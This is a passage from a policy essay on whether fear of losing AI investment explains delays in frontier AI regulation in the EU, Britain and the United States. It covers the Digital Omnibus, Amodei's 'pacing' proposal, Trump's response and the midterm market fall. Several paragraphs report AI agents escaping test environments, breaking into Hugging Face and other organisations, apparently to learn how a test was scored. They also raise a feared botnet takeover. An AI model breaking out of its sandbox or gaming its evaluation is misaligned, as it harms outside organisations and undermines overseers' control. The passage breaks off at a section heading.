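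Britain is more exposed to AI share prices than to AI investment. The Bank of England has warned that a hypothetical fall in AI shares could reduce British GDP by as much as 2.2 percentage points, according to AJ Bell's *Rapid AI advances raising financial stability risks*. That is close to the 2.7 points that American growth would lose in Fitch's crash scenario, although the two estimates rest on different assumptions. British ministers therefore have reason to fear a US stock market crash, but a British testing requirement would be unlikely to cause one because the AI companies' main market is elsewhere.

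### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Its most detailed duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place, and AI that controls the safety of products such as medical devices and lifts. The European Commission proposed an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, in November 2025. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these duties were due to start.

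| Rule | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce them | 2 August 2026 | unchanged |
| High-risk duties for hiring, credit, policing and similar uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | none | 2 December 2026 |

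The postponement will permanently exempt some systems. A company that starts selling a high-risk system before the new date has to comply only if it later changes the design significantly, though the rules are stricter for systems that public authorities use. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) also reports the official explanation in the regulation's recitals, which is that the technical standards telling companies how to comply and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were both late.

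These reasons are plausible. Without a standard, a maker of hiring software would have had to guess how much testing the law requires, and in some countries it would have had no regulator to ask. But late standards do not explain everything in the Omnibus. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the regulation also eased requirements for certain categories of business. It was also part of a wider package of changes to digital law. The Commission evidently wanted to reduce the burden on companies as well as give them more time.

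Fear of losing AI capital spending is a poor explanation for the delay. Most high-risk duties fall on the companies that develop the systems, such as makers of hiring software or medical devices, and fewer fall on the employers, banks and insurers that use them. Few of these companies build large data centres. In this respect the delay resembles Colorado's retreat from its discrimination law.

### What the EU kept

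The Omnibus did not postpone the EU's frontier safety rules, which are the duties on general-purpose models. Every provider of these models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, which the Act presumes pose a "systemic risk", must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. That threshold is a tenth of California's. The Act applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, including an American developer whose data centres are all in the United States.

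Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. A company with $400 billion in yearly revenue could face a fine of $12 billion, while the maximum under California's SB 53 is $1 million. Investors could care even more about the power to restrict sales, since it resembles the power to block releases in the California bill that Newsom vetoed.

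The Commission has started to use its new position cautiously. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that it sent its first formal requests on 24 August. By October it had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reported that the Commission had found no breach of the Act and imposed no penalty.

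Lawyers doubt that the Act covers such incidents, because it generally exempts testing before a model goes on sale. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* responded that the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. If courts accept this, the Commission will have more authority over unreleased models than the Act's text suggests. The size of its staff may limit the Commission more than the law does. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began.

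The EU's record therefore fits the dependence argument better than its delay alone would suggest. The EU had little AI investment to lose and kept strong powers over frontier developers, as the argument predicts. But other factors could also explain why it kept them. The EU adopted the Act before AI spending became a prominent part of American growth, and keeping an existing law takes less political effort than passing a new one. Most of the developers the Act covers are American, so Europeans would bear only a small part of any loss in profits.

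### Britain's missing bill

Britain had no such law, but in July 2024 the new Labour government said in the King's Speech, which sets out planned legislation, that it would seek to place requirements on developers of "the most powerful artificial intelligence models". The bill would have required them to submit their models to the government's AI Security Institute for testing, according to Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months*. In early 2025 the government delayed the bill until at least that summer. Computing attributes the repeated delays to fear of a backlash from the Trump administration. A senior Labour source said there were "no hard proposals" for what the law would contain, so ministers may not have had a bill ready even without American pressure.

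Some 20 months after the promise, Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech*, an opinion article, complained that there had been neither a bill nor a consultation. The King's Speech of May 2026 again left out an AI bill, but it included a Regulating for Growth Bill. DLA Piper (2026) describes this bill as creating "sandboxes", controlled settings where companies can test new products, including AI.

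The name of that bill reflects the government's priorities. City AM's *What an AI bubble could mean for Reeves*, written when Rachel Reeves was chancellor, judged that Britain's growth strategy depended heavily on AI and on technology companies' investment. Ministers also hope that AI will make British workers more productive. *Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom* (Bellon, Deb and colleagues, 2026), a study by economists at the International Monetary Fund, cites an estimate that AI could raise productivity by 0.1 to 0.5% a year. The economists calculated that halving regulatory constraints and training more people in AI skills could together increase the output gains by two-thirds.

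That finding gives little support for delaying a frontier bill. The constraints in the study, such as licensing requirements in health care and limits on personal data, affect businesses that want to use AI, whereas the promised bill would have applied to a few developers. The economists also found that uncertainty about regulation was an obstacle, and urged the government to clarify its rules. Promising a bill and then leaving companies guessing for two years creates that kind of uncertainty.

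Parliament has pressed for legislation on similar grounds. A committee called for an AI bill in September 2026, and the House of Commons business committee followed in November with *Guardrails for Growth*, which calculated that AI could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years and argued that safeguards would give businesses the confidence to adopt it. According to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee wants a regulator that could pause high-risk training, delay or prohibit a model's release, and suspend services. The committee thus used economic growth to argue for powers at least as strong as those in SB 1047.

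Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, has moved towards the committee's view of the danger without accepting its remedy. His government was still struggling in October to agree on how far rules should go, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. On 30 November he told MPs that AI which could improve itself without human direction was bringing the world to "a dangerous tipping point". According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he will chair a cabinet committee on AI, seek an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027, and offer developers independent evaluation of their models. He asked companies to be transparent but announced no law requiring it.

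The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes a Financial Times assessment that AI had seemed "largely peripheral" to Burnham when he took office. He became alarmed after a cyberattack on the benefits ministry and a warning letter from the AI Security Institute. He was probably inattentive or doubtful before then, which is a simpler explanation for his first four months than economic constraint. Inattention or doubt doesn't explain why he still prefers voluntary cooperation, although a few days is too short to judge this preference.

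### Hope of investment and fear of losing it

A government without an AI investment boom to protect may still want to attract one. It would then be hoping for projects that companies have not yet built, and may build in another country, rather than fearing the loss of projects that already support jobs and growth.

Britain has more data-centre investment to gain than to lose. If Barbour ABI is right, yearly spending on new data centres will rise from £2.4 billion in 2025 to £10 billion by 2029, an increase of about three times the 2025 amount. The four American hyperscalers may increase their spending by little more than a third in 2027. The periods differ, but the hope of new investment should clearly matter more to the British government than to the American one.

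The hope of attracting investment is normally the weaker political motive, since nobody loses a job when a company decides not to build, but it can give companies more bargaining power. A hyperscaler cannot move its finished data centres out of Virginia, but it can compare several countries when choosing a European site. Oxford Economics thinks the Nordic countries and parts of southern Europe are attractive alternatives to established centres such as London and Frankfurt. A threat to build elsewhere is therefore credible in Europe, at least against rules that make data centres more expensive.

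The threat to move data centres abroad is much less credible against frontier safety rules, which apply to models sold in a country wherever the computers are. A developer that moved a planned data centre from London to Oslo would still have to submit its models for testing if it wanted British customers. Ministers could still hold back in the hope of investment if they believe executives reward friendly governments, or if they want the developers' money for other projects. According to LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to 'let rip' with AI*, OpenAI and Anthropic have offered up to £200 million for a new British biosecurity laboratory, twice what the government is contributing.

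The EU also hopes to attract AI investment. Poland Insight's *Why Is Europe Losing the AI Race?* reports that the EU has a €200 billion plan for new AI capacity and that its member states are courting American cloud companies. The EU kept its frontier duties anyway, so hope of investment does not always prevent regulation. European leaders also worry about falling behind. Chandler (2026), in *US-Europe Investment Gap Widens Due to AI Surge*, reports that Oxford Economics expects private investment to rise by 40% in the United States between 2021 and the end of 2027, but by less than 12% on average in France, Germany, Italy and Britain. Fear of falling behind can make any new burden on business unpopular, even one that would not affect where companies invest.

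A crash would help show whether a government had delayed rules because it hoped for new data centres or because it feared losing existing investment. In the first case, the government should become more willing to regulate once companies stopped expanding, since it would have little to gain by waiting. A government with the second motive would have reason to hold back until the investment was gone.

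### What two cases can show

Britain's delay shows that a government can be reluctant to regulate frontier AI even when its economy does not depend on AI investment for much of its growth. Dependence could still affect policy in the United States, because different governments can reach the same decision for different reasons. The EU's delay is weaker evidence because it concerned other kinds of AI.

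The EU and Britain also differ from the United States in ways unrelated to investment. The Commission does not face voters directly, and national governments take most of the blame for a recession, so Block's mechanism should be weaker in Brussels regardless of the size of the boom. Britain changed prime ministers during the delay. Comparing these three governments cannot isolate the effect of dependence, because there are at least as many possible explanations as governments.

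Britain may not be a separate case from the United States. If its ministers held back the bill because they feared the Trump administration would object, the explanation depends partly on why it would have objected. If it wanted to protect the American boom, American dependence would have helped delay the bill in a country that hardly shared that dependence. If it objected because it dislikes regulation or wants American companies to dominate foreign markets, the British delay has little to do with dependence in either country.

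## The September 2026 calls to slow AI development and the White House response

Few of the rules that governments had rejected or delayed by the summer of 2026 would have slowed AI development much. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed slowing it on purpose. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies were improving their models faster than they could make them safe. President Trump dismissed the warnings the next day and spent much of the following week attacking them.

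Trump usually cited China as his reason for refusing to slow AI development, and in his best-known remark about money, he was defending data centres. This weakens what otherwise looks like the best case for the dependence argument, because the government refused a proposal that might have ended an investment boom.

Amodei wrote after a summer in which AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, had broken into other organisations' computers. In July, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, apparently to learn how the test was scored. Anthropic also had less severe cases. According to the Anadolu Agency, it disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests.

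### What Amodei asked for

The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and did little damage, and Amodei admitted that this made it easy to dismiss. But he worried that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly might take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. AI was also improving much faster than before, mainly because companies had begun using it to build its successors.

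If Amodei is right, there is an economic case for slowing down. A pause might remove $250 billion of investment in 2027, which roughly equals the damage he feared from one botnet. The pause would arguably cost less, because a company that postpones a data centre keeps its money. But he offered his figure as a worry rather than a calculation.

He used "pacing" to mean that companies could keep training models but would take enough time to make them safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He thought even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the danger. He had seen little point in the pause that some people proposed in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about controlling powerful ones.

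| Amodei's proposal | Who would have to act | Probable effect on AI investment |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators with permanent, employee-like access to each developer | the companies; Anthropic committed itself at once | very small |
| Common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress in democratic countries | the companies together, with government support | potentially large, depending on the limits |
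| Coordination with authoritarian governments | the US and other democratic governments | potentially large |

The evaluators would work inside a developer much as some government supervisors work inside banks. They would report incidents and check whether the company followed its own safety practices. This arrangement would cost little more than the safety plans California requires.

Limits on the pace of progress could cost far more, and companies could not simply agree on them in private. Amodei noted that some kinds of coordination were "legally challenging", presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. The companies would therefore need the government's help, and the White House could block the most expensive part of the plan by refusing to help.

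He did not want a slowdown to let China overtake the United States. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also backed limits on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and stronger protection against model theft.

### Who agreed with him

Sam Altman of OpenAI said he agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development and also promised to let in outside evaluators. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". The newsletter writer Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, also expressed support.

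These endorsements committed the companies to very little. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Under his version, companies would still buy chips to train new models but earn less from those models, which would protect equipment makers for a while.

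OpenAI had already asked for mandatory national safety regulation, as Reuters reported on 9 September. Roytburg (2026), in *Trump tells Americans not to 'kill the golden goose'*, describes the requirements as "capability-based", meaning that a developer's duties would depend on what its models can do. By September, the two leading American developers were publicly asking for more regulation than the administration wanted to impose.

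In November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and listed steps that Anthropic was taking voluntarily. The blogger thezvi notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei intended these principles as a minimum and opposed broad preemption of state laws.

### Trump's reply

On 13 September, reporters asked Trump about the warnings at a golf course in Ireland. Common Dreams' *The Blind Leading the Sighted* quotes him as replying that "whoever wins AI wins" and that negative people were "bringing up things that won't happen". *Trump responds to rising AI safety concerns* (Hagstrom, 2026) reports that he also said AI would do "more good than bad".

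The next day Trump posted repeatedly about AI on Truth Social. He wrote that the only "guardrails" AI needed were "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and complained of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. According to Paul Krugman, he called concern about the technology's dangers a "hoax". He also told Americans not to "kill the Golden Goose". Roytburg writes that this is Trump's term for AI data centres, and that Trump has argued communities which resist them will end up "backwards and poor".

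Trump thus lumped data-centre rules together with limits on AI development. He directed his warning about lost riches at communities that resist construction, and he argued against slowing development on the grounds that China would benefit most. In another post, quoted in The National Memo's *'High IQ' Trump Says Nobody But He Should Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, he attributed the whole "outburst" to America's lead over other countries.

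Trump also wrote that his administration already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies and had stopped them from doing bad things. According to a CNN report quoted in The UnPopulist's *Trump's AI Plan* (2026), he accused Amodei of "now pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'". Prospective investors in Anthropic, which was preparing to go public, could have found a president's hint at criminal powers more worrying than a team of evaluators.

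In June, Trump had already told national security agencies to develop tests of how well advanced models can carry out cyberattacks, and to decide which systems count as a "covered frontier model". That order is more consistent with concern about national security than with a general wish to protect developers from scrutiny.

Vice President JD Vance objected to the companies' motives, telling reporters that their support for regulation seemed "like a bit of a Trojan Horse". He meant regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes its own regulations for its benefit. Vance does seem to think AI can be harmful, though. Around the same time, he told a Christian podcast that some uses of it carried "really, really weird spiritual dark energy". House Speaker Mike Johnson gave other reasons for inaction, saying that the companies disagreed about the guardrails and that Congress knew less about the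 technology than they did.

On 29 September, about two weeks after his posts, Trump signed the voluntary White House Accord with six AI companies. The companies later agreed to hire an external auditor, a weaker version of Amodei's evaluators. Neither that commitment nor their promised standards for internal controls limit how fast a company may improve its models.

Trump had therefore moved from rejecting new controls to accepting inexpensive ones, while still refusing a slowdown. The dependence argument predicts this position, but a president who cared only about beating China would have taken it too, since audits need not slow American developers.

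### How investors reacted

On Monday 14 September, the first trading day after the essay, Nvidia and other chipmakers fell by more than 3%, according to Roytburg, as investors considered that developers might deliberately slow down and need fewer data centres. Meta and Alphabet rose, and CrowdStrike and other cybersecurity companies gained 15% or more.

Investors apparently expected a slowdown to hurt some parts of the AI industry and help others. Chipmakers depend on orders from companies that build data centres, so slower development would hurt them first. Meta and Alphabet pay for the equipment, and slower development might let them spend less and keep more of their profits. Cybersecurity companies stood to gain from a weekend of warnings about AI agents that break into computers.

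A gain for Alphabet would not offset the loss of investment for the economy as a whole. If Alphabet spends $10 billion less on data centres, its shareholders may be pleased, but builders and equipment makers will lose orders. Imports would also fall, which would reduce the effect on US growth.

The direct damage that day was small. If chipmakers made up 15% of households' shares and fell by 3%, while other shares stayed the same on average, households would have lost about $250 billion of the $55.1 trillion they held in shares. If they cut spending by two cents for each dollar lost, they would spend about $5 billion less in a year, or less than 0.02% of GDP.

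The small fall doesn't mean that a real slowdown would be harmless, because a share price reflects both how much damage investors expect and how likely they think it is. If investors believed that a slowdown would cut chipmakers' value by 30%, and the weekend's events raised its probability from zero to one in ten, the shares would fall by 3%. Trump's opposition may also have limited the fall by making a slowdown less likely. An official who watched the market that day could reasonably have concluded that proposing a slowdown had done little damage but that adopting one might do much more.

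### How commentators explained the refusal

Krugman (2026) gave the most direct economic explanation in *Why Is Trump Still Boosting AI?*, published on Substack on 15 September. He argued that the AI boom had been the one part of Trump's economic record that seemed to be going right. Tariffs had raised prices without creating the jobs Trump expected, and the war with Iran had pushed diesel well above $6 a gallon, but AI was producing an investment boom and supporting share prices. Trump's officials, notably Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, had begun to claim that AI would also end inflation by reducing costs and cure the budget deficit through faster growth.

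Promises like these could make an administration more dependent on AI than one would expect from the growth figures. Even a slowdown that reduced growth by a few tenths of a percentage point would undermine Bessent's answer to inflation and the deficit. However, Krugman inferred a motive from Trump's situation, and he is a persistent critic of the president. He also thought Trump was too confident in his own judgement, and he did not rule out greed as a motive.

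CNN was more tentative, suggesting in an analysis published in Spanish by CNN Chile that Trump might be worried about the economy if enthusiasm for AI cooled while he was in office. It quoted Olu Sonola of Fitch, the agency behind the scenario of a 35% fall in shares, who said a sudden end to the boom would probably bring at least a year of stagnation or contraction. It also cited Goldman Sachs's chief equity strategist, who had said that AI investment was driving half of all profit growth in the S&P 500. These estimates gave Trump reason to worry but aren't evidence that he was worried. In a separate news report on his posts, CNN concluded that he put outpacing China and preserving AI's economic gains ahead of the public's concerns.

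The administration mainly cited competition with China. According to a Guardian report reprinted in Formosa Deportiva's *As White House shields the AI gold rush*, Trump and officials such as David Sacks, who by then co-chaired the president's council of science advisers, argued that new rules could slow American developers in that race. Sacks also called the companies' warnings political theatre and said existing laws were largely sufficient. In May, he had instead argued from economic growth, equating stopping AI with halting the economy.

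Fear of falling behind China only partly explains Trump's other decisions. Someone with only that fear should welcome a slowdown that China verifiably joined. Yet when Xi Jinping came to Washington later that September, Trump rejected calls to negotiate guardrails with Xi on the most advanced models, according to the Los Angeles Times. Axios reported that the two governments agreed on a channel for AI incidents and on further talks, which was much less than Amodei wanted. Trump may simply have doubted that anyone could verify China's compliance. But he had also allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China, while Amodei wanted tighter limits on such exports.

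China did not welcome the proposal, either. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, which called it an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers". This response would be odd if a slowdown would obviously benefit China, although the newspaper may have been objecting mostly to the limits on chips.

### The Trump family's investments

In *Why Does Trump Love AI?* (2026), a post reprinted by Truthdig, former labor secretary Robert Reich suggests a financial motive, pointing to Donald Trump Jr. and Eric Trump's investments in American Data Centers, an AI infrastructure firm. Krugman called the post good but thought it left out how much the president needed the AI boom.

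The family's interests go well beyond that company. A Washington Post analysis, summarised in Reporter.gr's *Η οικογένεια Τραμπ έχει κάνει... all in στην τεχνητή νοημοσύνη*, found almost 30,000 transactions in the president's investment accounts since his return to office. They included purchases of shares in Dell, the chipmaker Micron and the power-equipment company GE Vernova. Donald Trump Jr. is also a partner in 1789 Capital, which has invested in xAI and the chipmaker Cerebras. ABC News' *Trump sons' investments have won billions in Pentagon contracts since his election* (2026) covers the brothers' defence business.

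The White House denied any conflict of interest. A spokesman said independent managers ran the president's investments, partly through automated portfolios that track share indexes, and that neither Trump nor his family could influence their decisions. This answers the charge that he picks shares, but he would still profit if AI shares rose. He has not put his assets in a blind trust, which would keep him from knowing what he owned.

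The order of events is evidence against Reich's explanation of why the policy began. RTVI's *«Звонок поступил из Белого дома»*, a Russian summary of the Guardian report, says that the brothers helped launch American Data Centers some weeks after their father revoked Biden's AI safety measures. The family may have invested because it expected light regulation, and the investments may since have given Trump another reason to keep it light. The Guardian said it was not clear that the family's interests were driving his policy.

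Reich's explanation is also hard to separate from Krugman's. A crash would hurt both the president's record and his relatives' businesses, and a rule that threatened one would usually threaten the other. Aid that helped the family's companies but not the wider boom would be evidence for Reich's explanation. One example may be the Pentagon's $620 million loan to Vulcan Elements, a maker of rare-earth magnets in which 1789 Capital had bought a stake three months earlier. But the loan concerned defence spending, so it is weak evidence about why Trump opposed limits on AI development.

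### What Trump reportedly said in private

Shortly before the November election, the Los Angeles Times reported that Trump had privately expressed concern that "public hysteria over AI could jolt markets", which the paper described as excessively concentrated in AI shares. This report is the closest thing to direct evidence that fear of losing the boom influenced his response. For most other episodes, there is no private record.

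The newspaper stated this in its own voice, without naming or describing a source. It gave no date for the remark and did not quote Trump, so "hysteria" may be the reporter's word. Readers cannot tell whether the information came from someone in the room, from several people who agreed, or from someone with a reason to make the president look worried. A serious newspaper presumably had grounds for printing the claim, but it is much weaker evidence than a memo or sworn testimony.

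The report is plausible because it fits what Trump does in public. According to the Washington Post analysis, he has repeatedly linked his economic image to rising share prices. The fall in chipmakers' shares on 14 September gave him a recent example of how warnings could affect the market.

But even if the report is accurate, Trump was worried about public alarm, not the cost of a safety rule. That would explain why he called the warnings a hoax and attacked the people who made them. It is a weaker explanation for his refusal to regulate, because a modest law might have reassured frightened voters and investors. The accord he signed on 29 September could have served the same purpose. But he might have feared that any new law would confirm that the danger was real. The report doesn't show which effect he expected.

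### The companies that wanted limits

Some of the AI companies asked the government to limit them, and it refused, so their lobbying cannot explain the refusal in any simple way. This differs from the usual account of business power, in which companies threaten to invest less and the government gives way.

Other companies may have opposed a slowdown. It would reduce the need for the chips Nvidia sells, and the Post's analysis lists Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg among the influential industry figures with ties to Trump. The National Memo reports that the AI industry had spent millions on elections through political committees that oppose federal rules. Instrumental power therefore remains a possible explanation, but it would have to come from a different part of the industry than the executives who endorsed Amodei.

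Those executives may also have had selfish reasons. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that regulation could only benefit the large developers, because they can afford safety teams and lawyers that smaller rivals cannot. A limit on everyone's progress could also preserve the leading developers' advantage. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would not require developers to give up their commercial advantage. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and a warning that its products were dangerously powerful could also serve as advertising.

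Common Dreams argued instead that three rival companies had asked for restraint "against their own immediate interest". Parts of Amodei's proposal support this. Evaluators with the same access as an employee would see the leading companies' failures, while small firms outside the frontier would not have to let evaluators in. Amodei's later opposition to broad preemption also does not fit well with regulatory capture, since a company that wanted one convenient federal rule would normally want it to replace the state laws.

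Vance therefore had good reason to be suspicious and to examine the proposal closely, but not to reject every form of it. Congress could, for example, require evaluators only at developers with revenue above a high threshold, which would exempt the smaller rivals Luria mentioned.

Amodei and Altman were not threatening to stop investing when they made their request, so if economic dependence affected Trump's decision, it probably did so through Trump's own expectation of what the market would do. This is the automatic kind of structural power that Block described, and it could constrain officials even when the best-known AI companies want them to act.

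### An unpopular position before an election

Trump took this position 50 days before the midterm elections of 3 November, and most voters disagreed with him. Roytburg cites an Annenberg Public Policy Center poll in which 61% of Americans, including 54% of Republicans, opposed a new data centre in their community. In a poll released on 16 September, 57% said Trump had handled AI poorly, up seven points since March. Those answers partly reflect anger about electricity bills. Krugman's *One More Reason Americans Hate AI* cites a Wall Street Journal poll more directly relevant to Amodei's proposal, in which only 28% wanted AI to move ahead at full speed and 7% trusted Trump's leadership in regulating it.

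Polls favored slowing AI down, but the president did not promise to do so. Block's theory can explain this because it assumes that voters punish a president more severely for a recession than for an unpopular policy. The explanation is less convincing for an election seven weeks away. Even a law passed in September could hardly have caused a recession by early November, and growth figures for the autumn would not appear until after the vote. Share prices were the only part of the boom that could have collapsed before then, which is one reason the Los Angeles Times report matters.

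Trump may have been thinking beyond the midterms. He had more than two years left in office, and CNN's analysis suggested that he feared a slump before he left. Because the Constitution bars him from another term, he had less to fear from angry voters than Republican candidates did. He could protect the economy, or his family's investments, while they lost votes because of his unpopularity. After the Republicans' defeat, he still called himself "100% in favor" of AI, according to The Daily Beast's *Routed Trump Delivers Bizarre Lecture to 'Foolish' Leaders*.

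Members of the House, who did have to face the voters, voted 417 to 3 on 16 September to make data centres pay for the grid upgrades they need. The bill would raise the cost of the investment Trump was defending, though perhaps by little enough for hyperscalers to absorb. But if fear of ending the boom had been widespread in Congress, more than three members would probably have voted against the bill.

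## The November 2026 election and the fall in AI shares

On 3 November 2026 Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Two days later the technology-heavy Nasdaq fell 5.52%, and most reporters attributed the drop to fear of what Democrats might do to the AI industry. If governments avoid costly rules because they fear a crash, the drop should have given Democrats good reason to weaken their plans. Over the next month, leading Democrats mostly kept or hardened their positions. But the new Congress had not yet met, and investors seem to have worried more about limits on data centers than about rules for AI models.

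### A vote against data centres

Lau and colleagues put the Democrats' majority in the next Congress at 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The party also took six governorships from Republicans, which gave it 30. Business Standard's *Why Democrats' win in US midterms could spell trouble* cites a CNBC poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres an important or major issue in their choice. Of those voters, 65% chose a Democrat for Congress, so roughly 36% of all voters both considered the issue important and voted Democratic. Because the question combined AI with data centres, the poll can't distinguish voters angry about electricity bills from those afraid of dangerous models.

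Data centres were on the ballot in at least 40 jurisdictions across ten states, and voters approved nearly every proposal to halt or restrict them. At least 14 municipalities in Ohio approved bans or restrictions, eight in Maine chose temporary moratoriums, and Emporia, Kansas, banned "high-impact" data centres. Most hyperscalers can avoid a few towns, so these votes alone probably removed little investment. They mattered more because they gave politicians evidence that a pause was popular.

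Opposition to data centres came from both parties. Freedom Bunker's *Democrats Spent Year Demanding Data Center Moratoriums* (2026), a strongly partisan article that blames Democrats for the moratoriums, acknowledges that some Republicans wanted them too. Mike Rogers, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Michigan, supported a one-year statewide moratorium, and Vivek Ramaswamy, who ran for governor of Ohio, wanted a temporary halt to approvals. Both lost to Democrats who also favoured some kind of pause, so no major candidate in either race wanted construction to continue uninterrupted.

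Texas mattered most to the industry. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated the Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had promised in October to impose "a moratorium, a ban, on all data center approvals" until the legislature passed laws to protect Texans. *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment* (Heffernan, 2026), a hostile opinion article, cites the research firm SemiAnalysis's estimate that Texas accounts for nearly 30% of the US data-centre capacity due to open in 2028.

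### Two days of trading

Share prices rose the day after the election. IBTimes UK's *Trump Takes Credit for Stock Market Surge After Democrats Win* gives the changes for both days, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Index | 4 November | 5 November | Both days together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones Industrial Average | +3% | −3.44% | about −0.5% |
| S&P 500 | +1.6% | −4.36% | about −2.8% |
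| Nasdaq Composite | +1.4% | −5.52% | about −4.2% |

Over the two days, the Dow, which has fewer technology companies, lost almost nothing. Companies in the S&P 500 lost $3 trillion of value on 5 November alone, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Nasdaq posts biggest daily drop in 19 months*. The $2 trillion figure in Nam (2026), *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout*, covers only technology shares. If households had borne the whole $3 trillion and cut spending by two cents for each dollar lost, they would have spent $60 billion less in a year, equal to 0.2% of GDP. The fall was too small to cause a recession by itself, but it was large enough to frighten politicians.

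Berkowitz (2026), in *Trump says voters should blame themselves for stock market rout*, called the fall an unusually delayed reaction, since investors had known the main results for a full day. The delay looks shorter within the AI industry. Chipmakers and neoclouds (firms that rent out computing capacity) had already fallen on 4 November, Reuters reported in *Nasdaq 100 eyes $1.8tn loss as Democratic win sparks AI delay fears* (2026). Hyperscalers rose that day because investors hoped slower construction would reduce the companies' spending. The same thing had happened on 14 September, after Amodei's essay. On 5 November hyperscalers fell too, but by much less than their suppliers.

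| Group | Falls on 5 November |
|---|---|
| Chipmakers | Micron 17.5%, AMD 17.3%, Broadcom 10.5%, Nvidia 9.3% |
| Neoclouds and data-centre operators | IREN and Applied Digital more than 14%, CoreWeave almost 10% |
| Power companies and their suppliers | GE Vernova 7.5%, Constellation Energy 2.5% |
| Hyperscalers | Meta 4%, Amazon 2.2%, Alphabet 2.2% |

### Why investors probably feared construction limits

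Audits and safety plans would mainly cost the developers of frontier models. They would hardly affect GE Vernova, which sells turbines to power stations, but a construction freeze would hurt it badly. Companies that sell chips, equipment and computing capacity lost the most. Alphabet and Meta, which develop frontier models, lost less, but their large advertising businesses make their shares a poor measure of how investors value a developer.

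Investors and analysts mostly talked about construction. Melissa Brown of the investment-software firm SimCorp told Reuters that some new members of Congress and governors wanted to slow the building of AI infrastructure, and that any slowdown would raise concerns even if they could not stop the building altogether. Analysts at the Swiss bank UBS estimated that construction pauses put around 30% of the capacity expected in 2028 at risk. Goldman Sachs, quoted by Freedom Bunker, calculated that the states where Democrats were likely to add restrictions had about 45% of planned US capacity, with about 25% in Texas alone. Goldman counted everything planned in those states, so its larger figure does not mean it expected more projects to fail than UBS did.

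Frontier safety bills were also public before the election. The FRONTIER Act had been before Congress since July, and Senator Sanders and Representative Casar had introduced their ban on superintelligence in September, yet the Nasdaq reached a record on 6 October. Investors may have ignored the bills because they expected Republicans to keep Congress, but a Democratic majority did not raise the cost of an audit.

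A pause in developing advanced models is harder to separate from a construction freeze, because both would reduce orders for chips. On 4 November Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona wrote that a pause should be at the top of the Democrats' agenda "on day 1", and Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, agreed. Their bill would stop all training and modification of AI systems that took 10^25 or more operations until a new federal department was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. Policymaking staff at AI companies who recklessly broke the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. Some investors may have feared this bill, but it needed the president's signature and Hinojosa's moratorium did not, so state limits on construction were the more immediate threat.

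The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, which Sanders introduced in March and Representative Ocasio-Cortez introduced in the House in June, would forbid building or upgrading AI data centres above 20 megawatts. The freeze would last until Congress passed laws that, among other things, required federal approval of AI products before release, protected electricity customers and gave each community a veto. Its sponsors would use the freeze as leverage to get safety rules. If investors took the bill seriously, refusing to pass safety rules would also be costly, because it would prolong the freeze.

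### What else could explain the fall

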